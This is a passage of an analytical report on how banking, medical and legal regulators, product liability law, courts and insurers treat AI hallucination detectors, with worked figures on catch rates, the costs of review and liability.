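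If a bank customizes a vendor's model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. Changing a detector's threshold arguably counts as customization, so a bank that raised the threshold on its groundedness check from 0.7 to 0.85 would need to record why and show how many more errors the check caught and how many more good answers it blocked.

The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies promise not to criticize a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

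Generative AI is still subject to supervision even though SR 26-2 leaves it out. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, banks should use their broader risk management and governance practices to choose controls for it. A bank must therefore control its chatbot without the three-part test its staff would have used to check those controls. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to sort out many of these concerns themselves.

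The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on model risk management, including banks' use of generative AI, but they don't seem to have done so as of early December. They have proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, September 11, 2026). Since banks buy many of their detectors, the final guidance could affect how banks vet those products. It may take a while, because the agencies extended the comment period on November 13 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

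### Some detectors are models and some aren't

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI but may still cover some detectors. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude rule-based software that uses no such theory, but include AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

| Detector | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
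|---|---|
| Entailment classifier that only returns a score, such as Vectara's | Inside, because it turns text into a probability and writes nothing |
| Language model fine-tuned as a classifier, such as Microsoft's | Unclear |
| LLM judge | Outside, as generative AI |
| Repeated sampling of a chatbot's answers | Probably outside, because it depends on generative AI |
| Citation or database lookup | Outside, as rule-based software |

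This is an interpretation of the definitions rather than a ruling by the agencies. If it is right, the guidance covers the small classifier that checks a chatbot but not the chatbot itself. A bank could also take its detector outside the guidance by replacing the classifier with an LLM judge, even though it has as much reason to test the judge as the classifier. The judge's verdicts depend on a prompt that anyone on the team can edit.

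Similarly, the old definition of a model in SR 11-7 covered methods with qualitative inputs only if their output was quantitative. It therefore easily covered a groundedness score of 0.83 but was always an awkward fit for a chatbot's written answer.

### The OCC's questions for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework has sixteen components and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It uses "Super Intelligence", a term from a September executive order, for everything the OCC previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026).

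The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a detector on a chatbot that quotes mortgage rates needs more testing than the same detector on summaries of internal meetings.

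Two of the components are closely relevant to detectors. One is monitoring, which may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An overall accuracy figure measures only average performance. A detector that classifies 95% of replies correctly might still miss most wrong interest rates if customers rarely ask about rates.

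The other component concerns human review. A person "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. An employee who reads a letter before sending it is in the loop. A live chatbot can only have someone on the loop, because nobody can approve thousands of replies a day. The detector is then the only check on most replies before they reach a customer, so its misses matter more.

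The framework also loosely applies the older ideas about model risk to generative AI. The OCC treats some of them as "instructive" and accepts that a bank may need to adapt how often and how independently it tests a system that changes often, gives varying answers or belongs to a vendor, all of which can be true of a detector.

The OCC's framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of super intelligence uses "may" and "could" throughout. Banks do not have to measure themselves against it, and it creates no new expectations for them (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). They would still be unwise to ignore it, because it lists what examiners may ask. The OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations (Tolomia, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a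 core focus*, 2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

### Brokers and British banks

FINRA, a nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US brokerage firms. It published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025, so the next annual edition is probably due soon. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the FINRA report's section on generative AI in detail.

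FINRA defines a hallucination as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual". An answer can match an outdated source and still meet that definition, so a broker whose detector checks only groundedness also needs someone to keep the source documents current.

FINRA encourages firms to test generative AI for accuracy and reliability, among other things. It is more specific about monitoring after launch, suggesting that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version was in use and when, and have people regularly check for errors. Version records would be particularly useful for a detector because a firm that finds a run of wrong replies from March could check whether the vendor had changed the detector in February.

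Firms that use generative AI in their supervision should also have policies on the reliability and accuracy of the models. Such policies would seem to cover an LLM judge that screens messages to customers. FINRA lists due diligence on vendors of mission-critical systems, both before and after purchase, as an effective practice. The report creates no new rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and communications with the public apply whatever technology a firm uses.

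British guidance is closer to the old American approach. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers the regulator's expectations on model risk. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, unlike the American definitions, and that could include a chatbot's answer as well as a detector's score.

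SS1/23 asks banks that use vendor models to confirm that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, to validate their own use of the model, and to monitor its performance using their own outcomes. To meet the last expectation, a bank would have to compare the detector's verdicts with correct answers to its own customers' questions, because a vendor's benchmark score wouldn't be enough. The statement doesn't specify how good the results must be.

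### Scribes and the definition of a medical device

In the United States, much of the software that drafts or checks clinical notes can reach hospitals without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing its error rate. The FDA regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts several kinds, including administrative software, many electronic record functions and some software that gives clinicians recommendations.

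Software in the last group has to meet several conditions. For example, it can't analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis or a drug comes much closer to diagnosing patients than one that only records what was said.

A detector raises the same question if it does more than compare two texts. If it marks "50 mg" and shows the transcript line with "25 mg", the clinician can see the basis for the flag. If it warns that 50 mg is too much for this patient, it is giving clinical advice, and the vendor would have to show that the clinician could check the reasoning. The independent review condition concerns the software's design, not its accuracy, so a detector that catches 60% of errors could meet it as easily as one that catches 95%.

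A hospital in England has to produce more paperwork of its own. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats products that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices, which need at least the lowest class of registration. It also refers to two binding clinical safety standards. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and keep a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys the product.

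A wrong dose in a drafted note would be one hazard in that safety case. The hospital would estimate how likely it is and how much harm it could do, then list the controls that reduce the risk, such as a detection layer and the clinician's review. The layer's miss rate would fit naturally here, but the standards don't prescribe one, and a safety officer without a measured rate can enter a judgement such as "low". A hospital that used the vendor's catch rate to support that judgement would need to know whether the errors in the vendor's test were planted.

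The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to find out how a vendor tested its product, consider whether the test fits their own patients, and monitor quality after deployment. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially. Shared reports could help hospitals learn about errors that a detector keeps missing, but, like court cases, they wouldn't provide a miss rate.

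### Lawyers have to check, whatever the software found

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has published the most direct text on hallucinations in any of the three sectors. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). In August it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026).

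The notice asks solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. A database lookup can help check that the case exists and the citation is right, which covers about half of the list. Someone still has to read the case, or at least the passage that a more capable checker has found, to judge whether it is relevant and helps the argument.

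The SRA's notice has more force than the American banking guidance, though it isn't a rule. The SRA takes it into account in its decisions, and solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action. The duties behind it, to the court and to clients, come from binding codes of conduct. The SRA also warns that relying on AI output is no defence for a false citation. It doesn't discuss detectors, but a clean result from one would presumably be no defence either, at least if the detector was the only check.

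Supervisors also remain accountable for work done by the people they manage, and the firm's compliance officer must take reasonable steps to make sure that this supervision works. At least one of the people supervising a firm's regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years.

The SRA's concern with confidentiality affects the choice of detector. Firms should put client information into an AI system only with suitable safeguards, and should make sure the supplier doesn't keep it longer than necessary or train models on it without authorization. A cloud-based detector receives the draft and often the documents behind it, so these conditions apply to the detector as well as to the program that wrote the draft. This favors detectors that a firm can run on its own machines, such as Lynx, provided they are accurate enough.

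The SRA updated its general guidance on supervision in June, after the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Mazur* (SRA, 2026). The court confirmed that people who aren't authorized lawyers may carry out litigation tasks under the supervision of someone who is. According to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the guidance makes clear that supervision structures on paper are not enough. The guidance is about supervising people, but the same principle would apply to a firm that owns a citation checker and never monitors whether its lawyers use it.

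American lawyers have more explicit advice on when testing a tool can replace checking its output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises that the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not review every contract by hand after testing the tool on a smaller subset and finding the summaries accurate.

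This is close to asking for validation, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the subset should be. A lawyer who checked 30 summaries and found no errors could rule out only an error rate above about 10%, by the rule of three. With 300 summaries, the limit would be about 1%. The opinion is advisory, since the binding rules come from each state.

Some judges require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted text. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, proposed a similar rule that year but decided against it in 2024.

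A certificate makes a lawyer think before signing and makes a false statement easier to punish, but it is weak evidence that the citations were checked well. State Farm's lawyer believed that the software had checked the citations, and could have signed a loosely worded certificate in good faith. Judge Starr's wording is better because it requires a person to do the checking and specifies what they must check against.

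### Rules and standards that cut across sectors

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a published accuracy figure. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias.

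These duties cover a limited range of products. The high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that helps judges interpret the law, but a bank's general chatbot or a law firm's research tool would usually fall outside it. A scribe could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even then, the accuracy figure would describe the whole system, so the provider wouldn't necessarily have to publish a separate catch rate for the detector inside it.

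Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. It uses "confabulation" to mean false content that a model states with confidence. Its suggested actions include checking sources and citations before and after deployment, and not generalizing about a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. The second suggestion would rule out much vendor marketing, such as claims about discharge summaries based on a detector's score on question-answering benchmarks.

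AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, addresses detectors more directly. It calls for safeguards against hallucinated outputs, which companies can document with evidence such as groundedness checks, and for third-party testing for hallucinations. A company needs to meet the standard only if it wants the certificate or a customer demands one. A buyer should still ask for the test results, because a certificate can confirm that a groundedness check exists without showing how many errors the check misses.

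### Having a control and showing that it works

Critics of this kind of regulation argue that it rewards firms more for having a control than for showing that it works. The table lists what a firm would need to show to follow each text, whether the text is binding, and what numbers it contains.

| Text | Does it bind? | Evidence that bears on a detector | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (until April 2026) | No, though banks treated it as an expectation | Independent validation, including outcomes | Review at least once a year |
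| SR 26-2 | No | Outcomes and monitoring, for detectors it covers | $30 billion in assets |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Testing and monitoring in proportion to the risk | No accuracy minimum |
| FINRA report | No, but the underlying rules do | Accuracy tests, logs, version records, human checks | No accuracy minimum |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Sets supervisory expectations | Performance on the bank's own outcomes | No accuracy minimum |
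| NHS England guidance | The safety standards behind it do | Hazards, their likelihood and the controls | No accuracy minimum |
| Joint Commission guidance | No | The vendor's tests and later monitoring | No accuracy minimum |
| SRA warning notice | The codes behind it do | Checked citations and effective supervision | Three years' practice for a supervisor |
| ABA Opinion 512 | No | A test on a subset, for some tasks | No sample size |
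| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Declared accuracy and the metric used | Chosen by the provider |
| NIST profile | No | Systematic tests and source checks | No accuracy minimum |
| AIUC-1 | Only by choice or contract | Safeguards and outside testing | No accuracy minimum |

The criticism is partly unfair. Nearly every text mentions testing, monitoring or effective supervision, and several clearly oppose controls that exist only on paper. One of the six pillars of the OCC's framework is evidence that controls keep working. SS1/23 asks for results from the bank's own use, and even the lighter SR 26-2 keeps outcomes analysis.

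The specific instructions from regulators and professional bodies mostly concern things that are easy to inspect, such as logs, named supervisors, policies and signatures. Their guidance on effectiveness is more general. An examiner can quickly see whether a bank has kept its output logs, but it takes much more work to tell whether the bank's detector catches 50% or 95% of wrong replies. Most of these texts don't require the bank to find out.

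Suppose a bank's detector performs like the one in the hospital example, flagging 755 of 10,000 chatbot replies. The bank logs every reply, records the detector's version and has staff review each flag, and they find that 270 are correct. The bank now knows the detector's precision (36%) but not its catch rate, because nobody has checked the 9,245 replies the detector didn't flag.

To estimate the catch rate, the bank could check a random sample of those replies. If staff read 600 and found two errors, the best estimate would be 31 missed errors overall and a catch rate of about 90%, but because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Reading 3,000 and finding ten errors would narrow the range to roughly 83% to 95%. At two minutes a reply, this larger check would take 100 hours on top of the 25 spent on flags, or $7,500 in all at $60 an hour. A large bank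 could easily afford that, and a regulator could reasonably expect it for a chatbot that discusses loans.

The rules on human review have the same gap. The SRA, FINRA and NHS England all rely on a person checking the output, and the EU requires systems that people can oversee, but none of them asks a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, the physicians adequately fixed only 25% to 35% of the planted errors. If a hospital's reviewers did no better, its records could accurately show that a doctor had checked every message even though most of the errors had not been adequately fixed.

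Buyers can measure accuracy and still largely ignore it when choosing a product. Ontario's purchasing agency scored AI scribes on accuracy but gave the scores so little weight that they hardly mattered.

### The case for leaving numbers out

Regulators have good reasons not to set a minimum catch rate. The technology changes faster than rules do. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, suggests that the agencies may have left generative AI out of SR 26-2 more for this reason than from a wish to step back from oversight. A minimum based on 2024 detectors would probably be too easy for today's detectors to meet, and vendors might stop improving once they had reached it.

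A minimum would also be easy to game. If a regulator required detectors to catch 95% of hallucinations, Amazon's checker would have passed on its published test, where it caught 98.2% but refused to approve about 85% of the valid answers. The regulator could also limit false alarms, but the result would still depend on which errors the test contained. The type of detector that Chen and colleagues trained would pass a test that used planted errors but fail one that used natural errors.

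The acceptable miss rate also depends on the use. Missing one wrong answer in ten may be tolerable when customers ask about branch opening hours, but not when a nurse reads a drug dose from a summary. The SRA makes a broader version of this argument. It says that setting standards without prescribing how firms must meet them leaves firms free to adopt new tools and ways of working.

These are strong arguments against a universal pass mark, but not against measuring the catch rate. A regulator could require each firm to measure its detector's catch rate and false alarm rate on natural errors from its own work, explain its method, and justify the threshold it chose. The EU's Article 15 and the Texas settlement with Pieces go partway by making companies explain their accuracy figures without setting required values.

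Smaller firms would find this harder. A community bank or a two-lawyer practice may not produce enough text to contain many natural errors, and 125 hours of review is a serious burden for either. They could share a test set with similar firms, or limit the requirement to uses where an error could do real damage. The OCC's emphasis on consequences would support limiting the requirement, since it already asks examiners to tailor their work to the bank's size and the risks of each use.

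State attorneys general are also pressing for firmer rules. They have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and want it to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Their concern is wider than hallucinations. If Congress did act, a duty to measure and disclose error rates would be easier to keep up to date than a fixed percentage, because the law wouldn't have to change whenever the technology did.

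## Who is liable when a detector misses an error

Suppose a clinician tells a patient to keep taking 25 mg of metoprolol twice daily, but the AI scribe writes 50 mg. The scribe company's product includes another firm's hallucination detector, which misses the error. The clinician signs the note, and a colleague relies on it to prescribe 50 mg. The patient faints on the double dose and breaks a hip. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, or on any other error that a hallucination detector missed, so lawyers would have to argue it from general law. The patient could sue four parties.

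| Defendant | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who signed | Professional negligence | Showing that a competent clinician would have caught the error |
| Hospital | Liability for its staff, or its own negligence | Showing how a careful hospital would have tested and run the software |
| Scribe vendor | Product liability | Whether software counts as a product, and the clinician's signature |
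| Detector vendor | Product liability | The detector didn't write the error |

The easiest case to make is against the clinician, who said 25 mg aloud and then signed a note with 50 mg. The clinician's lawyer might cite the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, in which most physicians failed to fix each planted error, to argue that a competent doctor could miss one too. That defense is weak because courts ask what a competent doctor should do, even if many doctors are careless.

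An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient who wins against an employed clinician can usually recover damages from the hospital. But many American doctors are independent contractors, and their patients may have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it never tested the detector or kept using it after staff reported similar misses. Carelessness is hard to show when regulators set no minimum share of errors a detector must catch.

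American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app, but not over the ideas it expressed. A court could treat a wrong dose in a note as either one. Both vendors would also argue that the clinician's signature, not their software, caused the injury.

The hospital has different legal claims against its suppliers because it has a contract with at least one of them. It could sue for breach of contract if the software fell short of a promised error rate, or for misrepresentation if the hospital relied on a false marketing statement. So far, regulators have brought the known cases over accuracy claims, including those against Pieces and Workado.

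Even if the vendor's advertised catch rate was clearly false, the hospital would have to show that a detector with that rate would have caught this particular error. Suppose the vendor promised to catch 97% of errors and the product catches 70%. Out of 300 errors, it misses 90 instead of 9, so there is a 90% chance (81 of 90) that any one miss is due to the shortfall. If the product catches 95%, it misses 15 instead of 9, and the chance is only 40% (6 of 15). This calculation assumes that the promised detector would have caught every error the real one did. Under that assumption, the hospital can meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" only if the true miss rate is more than twice the promised one. Courts have used a similar doubling test for illnesses linked to chemicals.

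### What the contracts leave with the buyer

Vendors usually promise much less in their contracts than in their marketing. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for its logic-based checker, but under its standard customer agreement it supplies services "as is" and limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. At the classifier prices given earlier, a hospital with 120,000 notes a year would pay $684, so a cap of that kind wouldn't cover the cost of treating one broken hip.

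Companies that supply LLM judges also leave checking to the customer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made customers responsible for deciding when a person should review the output, and required them to warn their users to check factual statements independently before relying on them. If a hospital uses Claude as a judge, Claude's verdict that a dose is "supported" is itself output, so under these terms someone should check that verdict too.

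Banks can shift losses in the same way. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses caused by an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Large buyers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and Pieces wrote its guaranteed error rate into its contracts. A hospital with that leverage could ask for a measured catch rate on its own notes, with a remedy if the rate falls. These terms don't bind patients, who didn't sign them.

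### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, the patient would have a stronger case against both vendors. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

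Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Patients generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so the old law would still matter in a country that misses the deadline. Older software stays under the previous rules unless the vendor substantially modifies it. Replacing the model behind an LLM judge could count as a substantial modification if the change increases the risk and the vendor didn't foresee it in its first risk assessment.

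Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The directive gives a smoke alarm as an example, and a detector sold to check clinical notes seems similar. A general groundedness check for shop chatbots fits this description less well, because its main purpose may be to protect the shop's reputation.

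One missed error doesn't make a detector defective, and the vendor would argue that nobody expects software to catch every error. But courts also consider how the vendor presents the product, so advertising a 97% catch rate raises the level of safety that people can expect. A warning in the manual can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

If the detector was sold as a component and both vendors are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either the scribe vendor or the detector vendor. The detector vendor is liable if its component was defective, the scribe vendor agreed to include it, and the component made the scribe defective. The detector vendor could dispute the last condition because the scribe wrote the wrong dose. The patient would reply that the product was supposed to include a working safety check, and the check failed.

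The detector vendor is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the scribe's design or the scribe vendor's instructions. This could happen if the scribe vendor set the threshold too loosely or sent the detector only half of the transcript. A detector vendor would therefore be wise to keep a record of the settings it recommended. If it was a small company when it first sold the component, it can also agree with the scribe vendor that the scribe vendor won't recover compensation from it. This agreement doesn't limit what the patient can claim.

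A hospital that prompts its own LLM judge may also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The rules extend to products made for publicly funded services but exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a scribe company builds a free academic detector into its product, the company, not the detector's original developers, is liable for the detector's defects.

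Under the directive, vendors lose much of their usual defence that a clinician should have read the note. A manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital. The directive also treats a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable in some circumstances, so a patient could use research on automation bias to argue that a vendor should expect tired clinicians to skim text that software has already checked. Vendors can't use contracts to exclude or cap their liability to the patient.

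The new rules also make claims easier to prove. Once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of earlier misses. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. When technical complexity makes proof too difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Courts can protect trade secrets during this process, but vendors aren't automatically excused from disclosing them. A company that advertises a catch rate without a false alarm rate might have to disclose both.

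The directive has two large gaps. The first is that it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A vendor could argue that a wrong dose in a note is likewise just bad information. The patient would answer that the software is defective, even if the text it wrote is not a product. The patient's argument seems better, because the directive recognises that software can cause damage by running, but no court has decided the point.

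The second gap is that the rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Neither a bank customer who acts on a wrong interest rate nor a client who loses a case over an invented citation would have a claim under them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with one of its supporters in the European Parliament. The centrist parties there are split over bringing it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

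### Rulings on companies' chatbots

Customers who lose money have had some success under older law. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's web page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

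Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) extends the principle, arguing that a company should be responsible for its AI agents as it is for its human ones.

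The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. A company with good test results might do better. Air Canada's contractual defence failed because it didn't produce the relevant terms, so a company that did might be able to rely on them. A groundedness check against the linked page should have caught the error, and a future claimant could point out that such checks are now cheap. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

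German courts have since gone further. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic after its website chatbot falsely described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic surgery, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. The clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside company had trained it only on accurate texts. The site had at some point advertised other doctors who held such a title, so a careless groundedness check might have found support for the false answer.

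After the complaint, the clinic added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court reasoned that a clinic able to stop the false answers so easily must have controlled the chatbot all along. American courts generally can't treat a later fix as proof of negligence, but they can admit it as evidence of control if the defendant denies having control. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The German ruling was not final as of June, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

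A Munich ruling two weeks later came closest to discussing a detector. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. In LG München I (2026), the court held Google directly responsible because the summary contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It reasoned that Google was "certainly capable of verifying the content of the AI Overview against the sources" (translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*), which is what a groundedness check does. Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained.

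Google also argued that users know they should verify AI answers and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. After the ruling, Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar reasoning by courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg under other German laws.

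### Reasonable care and the detector's logs

A deployer could argue that running a detector shows reasonable care. The US case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) gives this argument some support. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. After the Hamm ruling, *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) recommended similar precautions to companies: guardrails, human review, monitoring and spot checks.

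Using a detector as evidence of care helps only where liability depends on fault. The Hamm and Munich cases concerned orders to stop, for which German law doesn't require fault, so even an excellent detector wouldn't have been a defence. The basic claim under the EU's new product liability rules doesn't require fault either. Care does matter in an ordinary negligence case, but the detector has to be good enough for its use to count as care. A hospital that had never measured how many errors its detector catches would have little evidence of care beyond having bought it.

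A detector's logs can prove that the deployer knew about the risk if the software flagged a wrong dose and someone dismissed the flag. If the detector missed the error, the log contains no warning, and the clinician can point to the clean result. A patient's lawyer would then have to look for less direct evidence that the deployer knew, such as earlier misses of the same kind or a decision to loosen the detector's threshold.

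That decision could look very bad in court. At the invented rates in the earlier example of 10,000 notes, the looser threshold lets 60 more errors through and saves the hospital about $900 in review time, or $15 per additional missed error.

American judges have a well-known formula for weighing such choices. Under *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

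B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the loss. The stricter threshold in the same example catches 21 more errors but adds 1,476 flags, which cost about $2,950 to review, or $140 per error. Under the formula, the stricter setting is worthwhile if the average missed error does more than $140 of harm. The break-even figure rises to about $280 if clinicians would have caught half of those errors anyway, and it could be higher if the extra false alarms made them careless.

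By the same reasoning, not running a detector at all may become negligent. At the original setting, the detector catches 270 errors for about $1,570 in software and review time, or less than $6 each. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't carry them. Courts traditionally defer more to professional custom in medical cases, so a hospital would probably have longer to adopt a detector before a court found it negligent.

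Deleting the logs to avoid these problems would be risky, because courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and EU rules presume that a product without legally required logging is defective. Logs are most damaging when they show that a hospital found a pattern of misses and did nothing. They can also help the defence. If the hospital sampled unflagged notes, found a pattern of misses and fixed it, the logs would give it dated evidence of care.

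### Insurance

A clinician's malpractice policy will often cover negligent care whether or not software was involved, but other policies are becoming less reliable for errors involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Such an exclusion would probably apply to the metoprolol error because a generative model wrote the note, even if the detector was a small classifier that generates no text. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to errors-and-omissions policies, which software vendors buy to cover customers' claims against them.

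Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla sets the expected level by testing the product first. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

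A policy like this may not cover an ordinary miss. If testing shows that a detector catches 90% of errors, the 30 misses among 300 errors are expected performance, and the hospital would need other insurance to cover the broken hip. The hospital could claim if the catch rate fell to 80%, but only with enough data to show the drop. Reliably distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 natural errors from before the change and 200 from after. If 3% of notes contain errors, people would have to review more than 6,000 notes for each sample.
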